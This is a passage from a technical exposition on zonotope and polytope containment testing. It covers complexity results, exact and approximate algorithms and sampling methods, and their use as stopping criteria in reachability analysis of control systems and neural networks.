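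Their proof hides a search over plus and minus signs inside the geometry. An example is the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. The numbers 3, 1 and 2 do, because $3 - 1 - 2 = 0$. Let the inner set be the part of the cube $[-1,1]^3$ where

$$|6x_1 + 2x_2 + 4x_3| \le 1,$$

and let the outer set be the octahedron $|x_1| + |x_2| + |x_3| \le 3 - \varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon > 0$. The corners of the cube stand for the possible choices of signs, and they are the only points of the cube where the three absolute values add up to 3. The corner $(1, -1, -1)$ satisfies the inner inequality, since $6 - 2 - 4 = 0$, but lies outside the octahedron. So containment fails because the numbers split evenly.

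The numbers 3, 1 and 1 cannot be split into two groups with equal sums. The inner inequality becomes $|6x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3| \le 1$, which excludes all eight corners, so the absolute values sum to at most $17/6 \approx 2.83$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the inner set lies inside the octahedron. In general, Freund and Orlin show that if the inner set contains no corner, it keeps a minimum distance from all of them, and they give a suitable $\varepsilon$ with a manageable number of digits. The inner set has $2n + 2$ inequalities and the outer set has $2n$ vertices, so a fast containment test would also solve the partition problem fast, which no known method does in general.

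When the dimension is fixed, containment can be tested in polynomial time. The method, given in a TU Darmstadt catalogue of polytope problems, is to enumerate the vertices of the inner polytope, which turns the hard case into an easy one.

The hardness carries over to outer AH-polytopes because every V-polytope is the image of the set of weights $\lambda$ under an affine map, and is therefore an AH-polytope. Zonotopes are a more restricted family, and it was less obvious whether containment is also hard to test for them.

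### The containment factor of two zonotopes

A zonotope has a short description but can have very many vertices and facets (faces of the highest dimension). With $m$ generators in $n$ dimensions, it can have up to $2\binom{m}{n-1}$ facets, which is 4,992,288 for 24 generators in 12 dimensions. Converting the outer zonotope into an H-polytope therefore makes the containment test easy, but the conversion itself can take an enormous amount of computation.

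Sadraddini and Tedrake left open whether an exact test could avoid such enumeration. *On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem* (Kulmburg and Althoff, 2021) showed that no polynomial-time exact test exists unless P = NP.

They begin with a single point. Let the outer zonotope have centre $d$ and let the columns of the matrix $H$ be its generators. A point $p$ lies inside if some coefficients $\beta$ between −1 and 1 satisfy $H\beta = p - d$. A linear program can find the coefficients whose largest absolute value is as small as possible:

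$$\|p - d\|_H = \min_{\beta}\; \|\beta\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad H\beta = p - d,$$

where $\|\beta\|_\infty$ is the largest of the absolute values $|\beta_i|$. The point lies inside exactly when this minimum is at most 1. A value of 0.8 means that the point would still lie inside if the outer zonotope shrank to 80% of its size.

This also explains why non-containment has a short proof. The proof is a single point of the inner zonotope, which a linear program can confirm lies outside the outer set. Such proofs put the containment problem in coNP. Containment has no comparably short proof in general, because it concerns every point of the inner set.

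Let the inner zonotope have centre $c$ and generator matrix $G$. Taking the worst point of the inner zonotope gives the containment factor

$$r \;=\; \max_{\|\alpha\|_\infty \le 1}\;\; \min_{H\beta \,=\, G\alpha + c - d}\; \|\beta\|_\infty .$$

The inner minimum gives a value for each point $c + G\alpha$ of the inner zonotope, and the outer maximum takes the largest of these values. Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff (2024), in *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes*, show that $r$ is the smallest factor by which the outer zonotope must scale about its centre to contain the inner one, so containment holds exactly when $r \le 1$.

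The factor is infinite if the outer zonotope is flat and the inner one does not lie in the same plane or subspace, because scaling cannot thicken a flat set. This happens easily in control loops. In the example with the delayed command, all initial pairs $(x, u)$ have $u = 0$, so they form a line segment. Once the reach set leaves that line, no scaling of the initial set can contain it.

### Why the maximum is hard to find

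The minimum in the formula is easy to compute, but the maximum is not, because the function being maximised is convex. An algorithm can minimise a convex function by moving downhill until it can go no lower, since any such point is the true minimum. If it tries to maximise the function by moving uphill, it can get stuck on a local peak below the true maximum.

Let the outer set be the diamond with centre 0 and generators $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, and the inner set the square with centre $(0.1, 0)$ and half-width 0.48. The measure of a point is then $|x_1| + |x_2|$. It equals 0.86 at the square's left corners, $(-0.38, \pm 0.48)$, and any small move from them within the square lowers it. An uphill search that starts on the left can therefore end at one of these corners, making the square appear to fit. But the measure is 1.06 at the right corners, $(0.58, \pm 0.48)$,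 which is above 1, so the square extends outside the diamond.

A convex function on a box attains its maximum at a corner, so the search only needs to cover coefficients $\alpha_i = \pm 1$. This makes it finite, but $m$ generators allow $2^m$ choices of sign, which is 1,024 for 10 generators and more than $10^{18}$ for 60.

The number of choices alone does not prove that the problem is hard, since a clever method might avoid trying them all. Kulmburg and Althoff rule this out with a reduction in which the inner set is simply a cube. They start from a problem that earlier researchers had proved NP-hard. Given a parallelotope, the higher-dimensional version of a parallelogram,

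$$\Pi = \{x : |z_i \cdot x| \le 1,\; i = 1, \dots, n\},$$

find the largest value $R$ that $|x_1| + \dots + |x_n|$ takes on it. Duality turns this into a question about cubes. Let $Q$ be the V-polytope with vertices $\pm z_1, \dots, \pm z_n$. The largest cube centred at the origin that fits into $Q$ has half-width $1/R$. This already shows that testing a zonotope against a V-polytope is hard, because a cube is a zonotope.

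In general $Q$ is not a zonotope, so they add one dimension. Write $v_1, \dots, v_{2n}$ for the vertices of $Q$, and choose a small number $a > 0$. The set

$$Z^* = \Big\{ \textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{2n} \mu_i\,(v_i, a) \;:\; 0 \le \mu_i \le 1 \Big\}$$

is a zonotope, and the extra coordinate acts as a height. At height $a$ the coefficients $\mu_i$ add up to 1, so the points there are weighted averages of the vertices, and the slice is an exact copy of $Q$. Lower slices are smaller copies. If $a$ is small enough, the largest cube around the centre of $Z^*$ touches the boundary in this lower part, and its half-width $s$ determines $R$:

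$$R = \frac{na - s}{a s}.$$

The case $n = 1$ is two-dimensional. If $\Pi$ is the interval $[-2, 2]$, then $Q$ is $[-\tfrac12, \tfrac12]$, and with $a = \tfrac14$ the zonotope is a rhombus with corners $(0,0)$, $(\pm\tfrac12, \tfrac14)$ and $(0, \tfrac12)$. The largest square around its centre has half-width $\tfrac16$, and the formula correctly gives $R = 2$. In higher dimensions, if we had a fast test for whether a zonotope contains a cube, we could find $s$ by running it on cubes of different sizes, which would solve the NP-hard problem.

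### Few dimensions or few generators

The hardness result concerns inputs in which everything may grow. Kulmburg and Althoff show that fixing any one of three quantities gives a polynomial-time test:

- If the number of inner generators is fixed at $m_1$, the inner zonotope has at most $2^{m_1}$ vertices, and each needs one linear program.
- If the number of outer generators is fixed, so is the largest possible number of outer facets, and each facet needs only the closed formula.
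- If the dimension $n$ is fixed, the number of outer facets grows at most like $m_2^{\,n-1}$, where $m_2$ is the number of outer generators.

The last case helps a lot in low dimensions but little in high ones. An outer zonotope with 100 generators has at most 200 sides in the plane, 9,900 facets in three dimensions, and about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ facets in 12 dimensions.

Containment is easy to test in any dimension when the outer set is a parallelotope, which has exactly $n$ independent generators. It has only $n$ pairs of facets, and the matrix $H$ is invertible, so each inner point has only one possible $\beta$. The containment factor is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of $H^{-1}[\,G \;\; c-d\,]$.

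For general zonotopes, there is almost certainly no exact containment test whose running time grows steeply with the dimension $n$ but only mildly with the number of generators, such as $2^n$ times the cube of the input size. Such a test would be called a fixed-parameter algorithm, with the dimension as the parameter. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) proves that zonotope non-containment is W[1]-hard in the dimension. A fixed-parameter algorithm for it would therefore give one for finding $k$ mutually connected nodes in a graph, with $k$ as the parameter, and experts believe that none exists.

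Froese and colleagues also proved a sharper bound, which assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. The bound says that the exponent of the input size in the running time must grow in proportion to the dimension. Enumerating the inner vertices takes about $m^{n-1}$ steps, times a polynomial, for $m$ inner generators in $n$ dimensions, and they conclude that this is essentially optimal. In 12 dimensions, doubling the number of generators multiplies $m^{n-1}$ by 2,048.

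The proof goes through neural networks. Consider a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, which they count as two layers:

$$g(x) = \sum_{i \in I^+} \max(0,\, w_i \cdot x) \;-\; \sum_{i \in I^-} \max(0,\, w_i \cdot x).$$

The function $\max(0, w \cdot x)$ is the support function of the line segment from 0 to $w$. Adding support functions corresponds to adding the sets, and a sum of line segments is a zonotope. So if $Z^+$ is the zonotope built from the weights in the first sum and $Z^-$ the one built from those in the second,

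$$g(x) = \rho_{Z^+}(x) - \rho_{Z^-}(x).$$

The network's output is positive for some input exactly when $Z^+$ extends further than $Z^-$ in some direction, which means that $Z^+$ does not lie inside $Z^-$. For example, the network

$$g(x) = \max(0, x_1) + \max(0, x_2) - \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$$

compares the unit square with its diagonal. The square does not lie inside the diagonal, and the input $(1, -1)$ indeed gives the output 1.

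Froese and colleagues show that finding a positive output is hard by encoding the search for $k$ mutually connected nodes in a graph as a network with $k$ inputs. Each input selects a node by its value. The network's output has narrow spikes where an input matches a node, and further spikes where two inputs match nodes that share an edge. The output reaches its highest possible value only if the $k$ selected nodes are all connected to each other, and otherwise stays at least 1 below it. Subtracting a constant makes the output positive in the first case and non-positive in the second, and one extra input removes the need for biases.

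An exact containment test between two zonotopes is therefore a network verification problem, with about one hidden neuron per generator. After bounding the controller's output, a tool has to solve a second, similar problem to determine whether it can stop. A general network verifier could, in principle, do the containment test.

### Exact algorithms and the sizes they reach

According to *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues, 2026), most zonotope containment algorithms either test exactly and take exponential time in the number of generators, or need restrictive assumptions.

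Vertex enumeration lists the vertices of the inner zonotope and solves a linear program for each. Facet enumeration lists the facets of the outer zonotope and applies the closed formula to each, and finding the facets takes nearly all of the time. Kulmburg and Althoff timed both methods in MATLAB on a laptop, using random zonotopes with twice as many generators as dimensions. Vertex enumeration took up to 120 seconds in six dimensions. Facet enumeration was typically fast in low dimensions but failed above ten, where it would have needed about 800 GB of memory. In 11 dimensions, an outer zonotope with 22 generators has at most 1,293,292 facets, and a list of them would fit in a fraction of a gigabyte. A program that used memory more efficiently could therefore probably handle somewhat higher dimensions, but the exponential growth in the number of facets would soon limit it too.

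A better exact method avoids looking at most of the vertices. Kulmburg, Brkan and Althoff, in *Search-based and Stochastic Solutions to the Zonotope and Ellipsotope Containment Problems*, choose the signs of the inner generators one at a time, which turns the list of vertices into a tree. They first measure each generator $g_i$ with the outer zonotope's norm $\|g_i\|_H$ and sort the generators from longest to shortest. After choosing signs $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_k$, the algorithm computes

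$$\Big\| c - d + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i g_i \Big\|_H \;+\; \sum_{i=k+1}^{m} \|g_i\|_H .$$

The first term measures the point reached so far, and the second is the most that the remaining generators can add. If the total is at most 1, no choice of the remaining signs can move the point outside the outer zonotope, so the algorithm discards the branch. If the first term alone exceeds 1, the algorithm stops and answers "no", because the partial sum is the point of the inner zonotope whose remaining coefficients are zero. Otherwise the algorithm continues the search, first trying the sign that gives the larger value.

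The square and the diamond show both outcomes. The square's centre is 0.1 away from the diamond's, and each of its two generators has length 0.48. The bound before any choice is $0.1 + 0.48 + 0.48 = 1.06$, which exceeds 1, so the algorithm has to start choosing signs. Choosing a minus sign for the horizontal generator lowers the bound to 0.86, so both left corners lie inside the diamond. Choosing a plus sign leaves the bound at 1.06, and the next choice reaches a corner outside the diamond. For a smaller square with the same centre and half-width 0.4, the first bound is 0.9, and the algorithm confirms containment without choosing any signs.

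In five dimensions with 10 generators per zonotope, the search took 0.47 seconds on average, again on a laptop. It outperformed plain vertex enumeration most when the inner zonotope was much smaller than the outer one. When the inner zonotope was large, both methods soon found a vertex outside the outer one. The search is slow when many inner vertices lie close to the outer boundary, because the bound then discards few branches. Its worst-case running time is still exponential.

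Kulmburg and colleagues also checked whether a quadrotor's final reach set, which had 600 generators, lay inside an ellipsoid that restricted only the three position coordinates. The check took 0.84 seconds. This time does not indicate how long comparing two reach sets would take, because measuring a point against an ellipsoid takes a short formula instead of a linear program.

### What this means for a loop that tests after every step

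A reachability tool that compares every new set with each earlier one makes $k$ comparisons at step $k$, or 1,275 over 50 steps. At 0.47 seconds each, these would take about ten minutes, even with only five state variables and 10 generators.

Real sets would soon have more generators, because every step adds those of the disturbance and usually others from enclosing the network's output. With 12 state variables, an initial box and 12 new generators per step, the set would have 612 generators after 50 steps. Tools therefore occasionally replace the list of generators with a shorter one, which makes the set somewhat larger.

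Nearly all tests in a run are negative, and these tend to be quicker than positive ones. A single point of the new set outside the old one is enough to end a test, and comparing the two sets' extents along the coordinate axes often shows that such a point exists. The slowest test tends to be the last, where the algorithm has to establish that no vertex of the new set lies outside the old one. If the sequence approaches containment slowly, the new set may also lie just inside the old one, with many vertices near the boundary, which makes the search slower.

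The return rule avoids most of this computation. The initial set is usually a box, so a tool can use the closed formula to test whether the box contains a zonotope, however many generators the zonotope has. This test takes negligible time compared with computing the reach set, so a tool can run it at every step, even if it runs the general comparison only at every tenth.

To make other comparisons equally fast, a tool can enclose some of its sets in boxes, parallelotopes or template polyhedra and use only those as outer sets. It must then compute the next step from the enlarged set, because the proof needs the later sets to cover the successors of the added states too. Enlarging the inner set only for the test is always safe. If a box around $E_k$ lies inside $E_j$, then so does $E_k$, and the only risk is that the test misses a containment.

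It is also safe to abandon an exact test that takes too long. The tool treats the set as not contained, computes the next set and tests again, so a time limit can delay or prevent the proof but never make it wrong. A linear-programming relaxation can often confirm containment in polynomial time, so the exact search is needed only for cases the relaxation cannot settle.

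## Faster tests that never wrongly report containment

Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time containment test for zonotopes or AH-polytopes gives a wrong answer on some inputs. For a tool that stops on containment, it is tolerable for the test to miss a containment but not to report one that doesn't hold.

If the test misses a containment, the tool computes another step and tries again. The loop $x^+ = 0.5x + w$ with $|w| \le 0.1$, started from $[-1, 1]$, has the reach sets $[-0.6, 0.6]$, $[-0.4, 0.4]$ and $[-0.3, 0.3]$, so its containment factors relative to the initial set are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. A crude test that recognises containment only when the factor is at most 0.5 would stop one step later than an exact test. (It can also cost the proof altogether. If the factors levelled off at 0.55, the crude test would never succeed.)

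A false report of containment invalidates the proof, however small the error. Suppose the state starts in $[0, 1]$ and drifts upwards by 0.001 per step. After one step it lies in $[0.001, 1.001]$, and the containment factor is 1.002. A test that allowed an overhang of 1% would report containment here, but after 10,000 steps the state is between 10 and 11. The tests below are therefore all one-sided, meaning that they may miss a containment but never report one that does not hold.

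### One affine map for the whole set

Sadraddini and Tedrake's test for AH-polytopes is a single linear program. Let the inner set be $\{\bar x + Xz : z \in P_x\}$ and the outer set $\{\bar y + Yy : y \in P_y\}$, where the parameters $z$ and $y$ range over the H-polytopes

$$P_x = \{z : H_x z \le h_x\}, \qquad P_y = \{y : H_y y \le h_y\}.$$

The inner set lies inside the outer one exactly when it extends no further in any direction $a$:

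$$\max_{z \in P_x} a \cdot (\bar x + Xz) \;\le\; \max_{y \in P_y} a \cdot (\bar y + Yy).$$

By linear-programming duality, the right-hand side equals the minimum of $u \cdot h_y + a \cdot \bar y$ over all multipliers $u \ge 0$ with $H_y^\top u = Y^\top a$. The left-hand side must not exceed this minimum, so for every $z$ in $P_x$, every direction $a$ and every such $u$,

$$a \cdot (\bar x + Xz) \;\le\; u \cdot h_y + a \cdot \bar y .$$

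Next, express the inner set in terms of the outer one by choosing a matrix $\Gamma$ and a vector $\beta$ with $X = Y\Gamma$ and $\bar y - \bar x = Y\beta$. If $P_x$ has an interior, containment guarantees that such a choice exists. Substituting it and replacing $Y^\top a$ by $H_y^\top u$ gives

$$u \cdot (h_y + H_y\beta - H_y\Gamma z) \;\ge\; 0 .$$

The test is exact up to this point, but the inequality multiplies two unknowns, $u$ and $z$, and checking it for all pairs is as hard as the original problem. Sadraddini and Tedrake therefore drop the restriction that $u$ come from some direction $a$ and require the inequality to hold for every $u \ge 0$. This condition is stricter, so the test is no longer exact and can reject a true containment, but it still cannot accept a false one.

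It is also much easier to check. The inequality holds for every $u \ge 0$ exactly when no entry of the bracket is negative, which means that $H_y\Gamma z \le h_y + H_y\beta$ for all $z$ in $P_x$. That is containment of one H-polytope in another, which a matrix $\Lambda$ of multipliers can prove. The complete test asks for $\Gamma$, $\beta$ and $\Lambda$ such that

$$X = Y\Gamma, \qquad \bar y - \bar x = Y\beta, \qquad \Lambda H_x = H_y\Gamma, \qquad \Lambda h_x \le h_y + H_y\beta, \qquad \Lambda \ge 0.$$

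All of these conditions are linear in the unknowns.

The geometric meaning is simpler than the derivation. The last three conditions ensure that the affine map $z \mapsto \Gamma z - \beta$ carries $P_x$ into $P_y$. The first two ensure that the new parameter describes the same point as the old one:

$$\bar y + Y(\Gamma z - \beta) = \bar y + Xz - (\bar y - \bar x) = \bar x + Xz .$$

So every inner point has a parameter in $P_y$ and lies in the outer set, which proves that the test is sound. True containment requires only that each inner point have some parameter in $P_y$, not that a single affine formula produce them all.

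The test's result can depend on how the tool describes the outer set as well as on its shape. Let the outer set be the square $[-1, 1]^2$, written as a V-polytope, so that its parameters are four weights that add up to 1. Let the inner set be the same square, written as a box. The weight on the vertex $(1, 1)$ must then be 1 at that corner and 0 at the other three. No affine function does this, because its values at opposite corners have the same sum for both pairs. The test therefore fails until the inner square is shrunk to half its width, where the weight $\tfrac14(1 \pm x_1 \pm x_2)$ for the vertex $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$ works. If the tool writes the outer square as a box too, the test is exact.

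Sadraddini and Tedrake give a similar example in which the outer set is the sum of a triangle and a thin rectangle. The test cannot confirm that this sum, rewritten as an H-polytope, lies inside itself. It confirms containment only for copies scaled to 68% or less.

The test is exact when the columns of $Y$ are linearly independent. Each point in the outer set then has only one parameter vector, which depends affinely on the point, so requiring an affine map doesn't exclude any true containment. This covers every outer H-polytope, because $Y$ is then the identity matrix.

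### The linear program for zonotopes

For two zonotopes, both parameter sets are boxes with all coordinates between −1 and 1. The map $z \mapsto \Gamma z - \beta$ carries one box into the other exactly when, in each row, the absolute values of the entries of $\Gamma$ and $\beta$ add up to at most 1. The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values.

As before, let the inner zonotope have centre $c$ and generator matrix $G$, and the outer one centre $d$ and generator matrix $H$. The tool can treat the difference between the centres as one more inner generator. Kulmburg and colleagues show that this leaves the containment factor $r$ unchanged. The outer zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so if it contains the inner zonotope it also contains the mirror image, and by convexity everything between the two. The linear program is then

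$$\hat r \;=\; \min_\Gamma \|\Gamma\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad H\Gamma = [\,G \;\; c-d\,],$$

and $\hat r \le 1$ proves containment. Column $j$ of $\Gamma$ is a recipe for building the $j$-th inner generator from the outer ones, and a row sum of at most 1 means that the recipes together never use more of an outer generator than there is.

Take two zonotopes with the same centre and

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 0.1 \\ 1.2 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

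The outer set is a hexagon and the inner set a thin rectangle along the diagonal. An obvious choice for $\Gamma$ is to copy $G$ into the first two rows and ignore the third outer generator:

$$\Gamma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 0.1 \\ 1.2 & -0.1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The row sums are 1.3, 1.3 and 0, so the norm is 1.3, which proves nothing. But the long inner generator points in the same direction as the third outer one. Building it from 0.8 of each outer generator gives $0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2$ in both coordinates, and

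$$\Gamma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.1 \\ 0.8 & -0.1 \\ 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

has the row sums 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. The norm is 0.9, so the rectangle lies inside the hexagon. For its corner $(1.3, 1.1)$, where both inner coefficients are 1, the matrix gives the outer coefficients 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, and indeed $0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3$ and $0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1$.

If the rectangle's centre were at $(0.1, 0.1)$ instead, $\Gamma$ would need a third column, such as $(0.1, 0.1, 0)$. The row sums would rise to 1, 1 and 0.8, just within the limit of 1.

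A proof needs only a $\Gamma$ with norm at most 1, so a solver can stop as soon as it finds one, even if a better one exists. Other software can then check the matrix without solving the linear program again. Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, pass it to a theorem prover to check.

### How far the linear program can be off

The value $\hat r$ is never smaller than the true containment factor. Kulmburg and colleagues, in their paper on approximability, proved that it is not arbitrarily larger either:

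$$r \;\le\; \hat r \;\le\; \sqrt m \; r,$$

where $m$ is the number of inner generators, including the centre difference if there is one. A value above $\sqrt m$ therefore proves that containment fails, and only values between 1 and $\sqrt m$ leave the question open. In the other direction, the test is certain to succeed once the inner set fits into the outer set shrunk by a factor of $\sqrt m$. For 600 generators this factor is about 24.5, so on its own the guarantee is of little use for long reachability runs.

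In the same paper, Kulmburg and colleagues show that, unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time method can improve the approximation factor for $r$ from $\sqrt m$ to a constant. NP = RP would mean that every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, which few researchers believe.

For a particular pair of sets, the solver's output can reveal that $\hat r$ is exact. Along with $\Gamma$, it can return a solution of the dual program, which assigns a vector $y_j$ to each inner generator $g_j$ and solves

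$$\max \sum_j g_j \cdot y_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \max_j |h_i \cdot y_j| \le 1,$$

where the $h_i$ are the outer generators. If all the vectors $y_j$ are equal up to sign, then $\hat r = r$. The common vector $y$ is a direction in which the outer set extends at most 1 from its centre and the inner set extends $\hat r$, so the outer set needs to grow by a factor of at least $\hat r$. In the example, $y = (\tfrac23, 0)$ serves for both generators. The outer extent is $\tfrac23 + 0 + \tfrac13 = 1$ and the inner extent is $0.8 + \tfrac{1}{15} \approx 0.867$. This is the exact containment factor, slightly below the 0.9 found by hand.

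If such a common direction exists and $\hat r$ exceeds 1, the linear program proves that containment fails, and no further test is needed. When the outer set is a parallelotope, the dual always has a solution with a common direction, but the closed formula already decides that case without a solver.

Measured errors are far smaller than the guarantee allows. Sadraddini and Tedrake tested over 10,000 random zonotopes in three to ten dimensions, with at most 12 generators each. For each pair, they compared the largest scale at which the inner zonotope fits with the largest scale at which the linear program can confirm that it fits. The two scales differed by less than 1% in nearly 98% of cases and never by more than 10%. A 10% difference corresponds to $\hat r \approx 1.11\,r$, while the guarantee for 12 generators allows $3.46\,r$.

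They had trouble finding any failure by hand. A random search eventually found a pair of zonotopes in three dimensions, the inner with three generators and the outer with five, where containment holds but the program fails to detect it. Shrinking the inner zonotope by less than 1% is enough for the program to confirm containment. They never found a failure in two dimensions.

These results are encouraging but cover only small sets. The errors grew slightly with the dimension, and Sadraddini and Tedrake expect that they may be significant above ten dimensions, where they could not compute the exact answer for comparison. Unlike the random zonotopes tested, reach sets can have hundreds of generators, many short and nearly parallel. We can't infer how the program performs on such sets from tests with 12 random generators.

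A loss of 1% matters mainly when the containment factor falls slowly. If the factor drops from 1.05 to 0.98 in one step, the linear program will probably confirm containment at the same step as an exact test. If the factor levels off at 0.995, an exact test succeeds, but the linear program may fail at every step.

### What the linear program costs

With $m$ inner and $l$ outer generators, $\Gamma$ has $ml$ unknown entries. Kulmburg and colleagues estimate that solving for them takes about $(ml)^{3.5}$ operations, so doubling both $m$ and $l$ multiplies the number of operations by 128. Two sets with 612 generators each, as in the earlier 12-dimensional example, give 374,544 unknowns. The dual program has only $mn$ main unknowns in $n$ dimensions, or 7,344 in this example, and Kulmburg and colleagues estimate that solving it takes $(mn)^{3.5}$ operations.

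Kulmburg and colleagues report in their paper on search and sampling that the linear program took on average about half as long as the exact tree search in five dimensions with 10 generators per set. The exact search is still practical at this size, so the linear program's advantage is small, but it grows with the number of generators.

Tools can also use the condition to design an invariant set rather than test a given one, since $X$ and $\bar x$ enter it linearly. Kulmburg and colleagues used it in an optimisation that searches for a large set of states to which a platoon of vehicles returns after a fixed time. For ten vehicles, with 20 state variables and 50 generators, the whole computation took about 30 minutes on a laptop.

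The linear program becomes too slow for much larger systems. In *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2021) estimate that its running time grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the dimension, and they consider it intractable above about 50 dimensions.

### Random sampling

Sampling gives a lower bound, $r_s$, on $r$. A tool can pick random vertices of the inner zonotope and measure how far out each lies relative to the outer one, or pick random facets of the outer zonotope and check whether the inner one crosses them. In both cases, $r_s$ is the largest value found.

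If $r_s$ exceeds 1, containment fails for certain. The sample that shows this is either a point of the inner set that lies outside the outer set or an outer inequality that the inner set violates, and the tool can check either one without relying on the random process that produced it. If $r_s$ is at most 1, all the samples were consistent with containment, but they may have missed a violation.

Kulmburg and colleagues attach a probability to this second outcome. One of their methods draws $N$ random points from the outer set, finds for each point a direction in which it lies furthest out relative to that set, and compares the two sets' extents in this direction. If the draws are uniform and $r_s \le 1$, the method reports containment with a confidence of at least

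$$1 - \Big(1 - \Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2+\varepsilon}\Big)^{n}\Big)^{N}, \qquad \varepsilon = 1 - r_s .$$

In five dimensions with 10,000 samples, this is 96% for $r_s = 0.5$ but only 6% for $r_s = 0.8$. In 12 dimensions it is 0.004% even for $r_s = 0.5$, and raising it to 95% would take about 730 million samples.

Even a probability of 99% would be too low to justify stopping. It describes the random draws, but the invariance proof is valid only if one set actually contains the other. Repeated testing increases the risk of error because the tool stops at the first positive result. If containment fails in all 1,275 comparisons of a 50-step run and each has an independent 1% chance of a false positive, the tool will almost certainly stop at one. Keeping the overall risk below 1% would require an error probability below about one in 130,000 for each comparison.

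In experiments by Kulmburg and colleagues with 10 generators in five dimensions, both vertex and facet sampling came closer to $r$ than the formula predicts. But these zonotopes are too small to show much about the accuracy of sampling. Ten generators allow only 1,024 choices of sign and 210 pairs of opposite facets, so 10,000 random draws come close to a full enumeration. Testing 10,000 facets took 0.09 seconds, compared with 0.47 seconds for the exact search and 3.2 seconds for testing 10,000 vertices, each of which needs its own linear program.

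Eisenbrand and colleagues proved a guarantee that depends on the dimension $d$ instead of the number of generators. Their algorithm needs the generators of the inner zonotope $Z$, but for the outer set $Q$ it needs only a way to check whether a given point lies inside. If $Q$ is a zonotope, each check takes one linear program.

Failures of containment can be hard to detect because $Z$ may stick out of $Q$ in a single unknown direction, and in high dimensions random vertices rarely reach far in any particular direction. The algorithm first changes coordinates so that the generators are spread roughly evenly over all directions. It then draws a random direction, records a point of $Z$ that lies far out along it, and shortens the generators most closely aligned with it. It repeats these steps, starting with the change of coordinates, for a number of rounds that grows only like $\log\log d$.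 For any fixed direction, one run has probability at least about $1/(d \log^4 d)$ of recording a point that reaches a fraction of order $\sqrt{\log d / d}$ of the zonotope's full extent in that direction.

The algorithm repeats the run about $d \log^4 d \cdot \log(1/\delta)$ times. It either finds a point of $Z$ outside $Q$ or reports that $Z$ lies inside a copy of $Q$ scaled up by a factor of order $\sqrt{d/\log d}$. The report is wrong with probability at most $\delta$.

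The positive report does not prove containment, because it may be wrong and it concerns the enlarged set. Enlarging $Z$ by the same factor before the test fixes only the second problem, so a stopping rule can use the algorithm only to refute containment. Its guarantee is still the best known for zonotopes in terms of the dimension, and Eisenbrand and colleagues showed that no method can improve its order of growth with polynomially many membership queries. A method that also uses the generators of the outer zonotope, as the linear program does, might improve it. The result also does not determine the constant in front of $\sqrt{d/\log d}$, so it does not show which method is more accurate in 12 dimensions.

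### Simpler inner and outer sets

A tool can also save time by simplifying one of the two sets before testing. It can enlarge the inner set or, for the test only, shrink the outer one. If the test then finds containment, containment also holds for the original sets.

In the worked example, neither simplified test confirms containment. The smallest box around the inner rectangle is $[-1.3, 1.3]^2$. Its corner $(1.3, -1.3)$ is outside the hexagon, because $x_1 - x_2$ is 2.6 there and at most 2 in the hexagon. Shrinking the hexagon by dropping its third generator leaves the square $[-1, 1]^2$, but the rectangle reaches 1.3 in each coordinate. The second test is the same as copying $G$ into $\Gamma$, because ignoring an outer generator means setting its row of $\Gamma$ to zero.

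The linear program on the original sets proves every containment that such shortcuts can prove. If it can show that the inner zonotope lies inside an intermediate zonotope, and that the intermediate zonotope lies inside the outer one, then composing the two affine maps gives a single affine map that proves the containment directly. The shortcuts therefore improve only speed, but they can improve it a lot. Enclosing a 12-dimensional inner set with 612 generators in a box leaves 12 generators, so $\Gamma$ has about a fiftieth of the entries.

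Müller and colleagues found a compromise between a box and a general zonotope. They verify neural networks that compute their output by applying the same layer until the result stops changing, and their tool tests for containment as it repeats the layer. Their outer sets are the sum of a parallelotope, with an invertible generator matrix $A$, and a box with half-widths $b$. The inner set has the same form except that its matrix $A'$ may have any number of columns. With half-widths $b'$ for the inner box, containment holds if, in every entry,

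$$|A^{-1}A'|\,\mathbf 1 \;+\; |A^{-1}|\,\max\big(0,\; |c-d| + b' - b\big) \;\le\; 1,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones and the bars take absolute values entry by entry. The outer box first absorbs as much as it can of the inner box and the centre difference. Whatever remains counts against the parallelotope, together with the inner generators. In effect, the formula picks one reasonable $\Gamma$ instead of searching for the best, so it can miss containments that the linear program would find.

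The test needs no solver. With $k$ inner generators in $n$ dimensions, it takes on the order of $n^2(n+k)$ operations, or roughly 90,000 for 612 generators in 12 dimensions.

However, the outer set must have this special form. To convert a general zonotope, Müller and colleagues choose $n$ new generator directions, express every old generator in terms of them and add up the absolute values of the coefficients. The resulting set is larger than the original, and because the next step starts from it, the loss of precision carries over. Boxes would be even faster, but they were too imprecise for these networks.

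### Which test to run first

Most comparisons in a run are negative, so a tool should begin with the cheapest ways of refuting containment and leave expensive tests for the few pairs that survive. For two zonotopes, a sensible order is:

1. If the outer set is a box or a parallelotope, apply the exact formula and accept its answer.
2. Otherwise, compare the two sets' extents along the coordinate axes and along any direction in which an earlier set stuck out. If the inner set extends further in even one of them, move on to the next step of the loop.
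3. If the outer set is a parallelotope plus a box, try the closed formula of Müller and colleagues. A positive answer is a proof.
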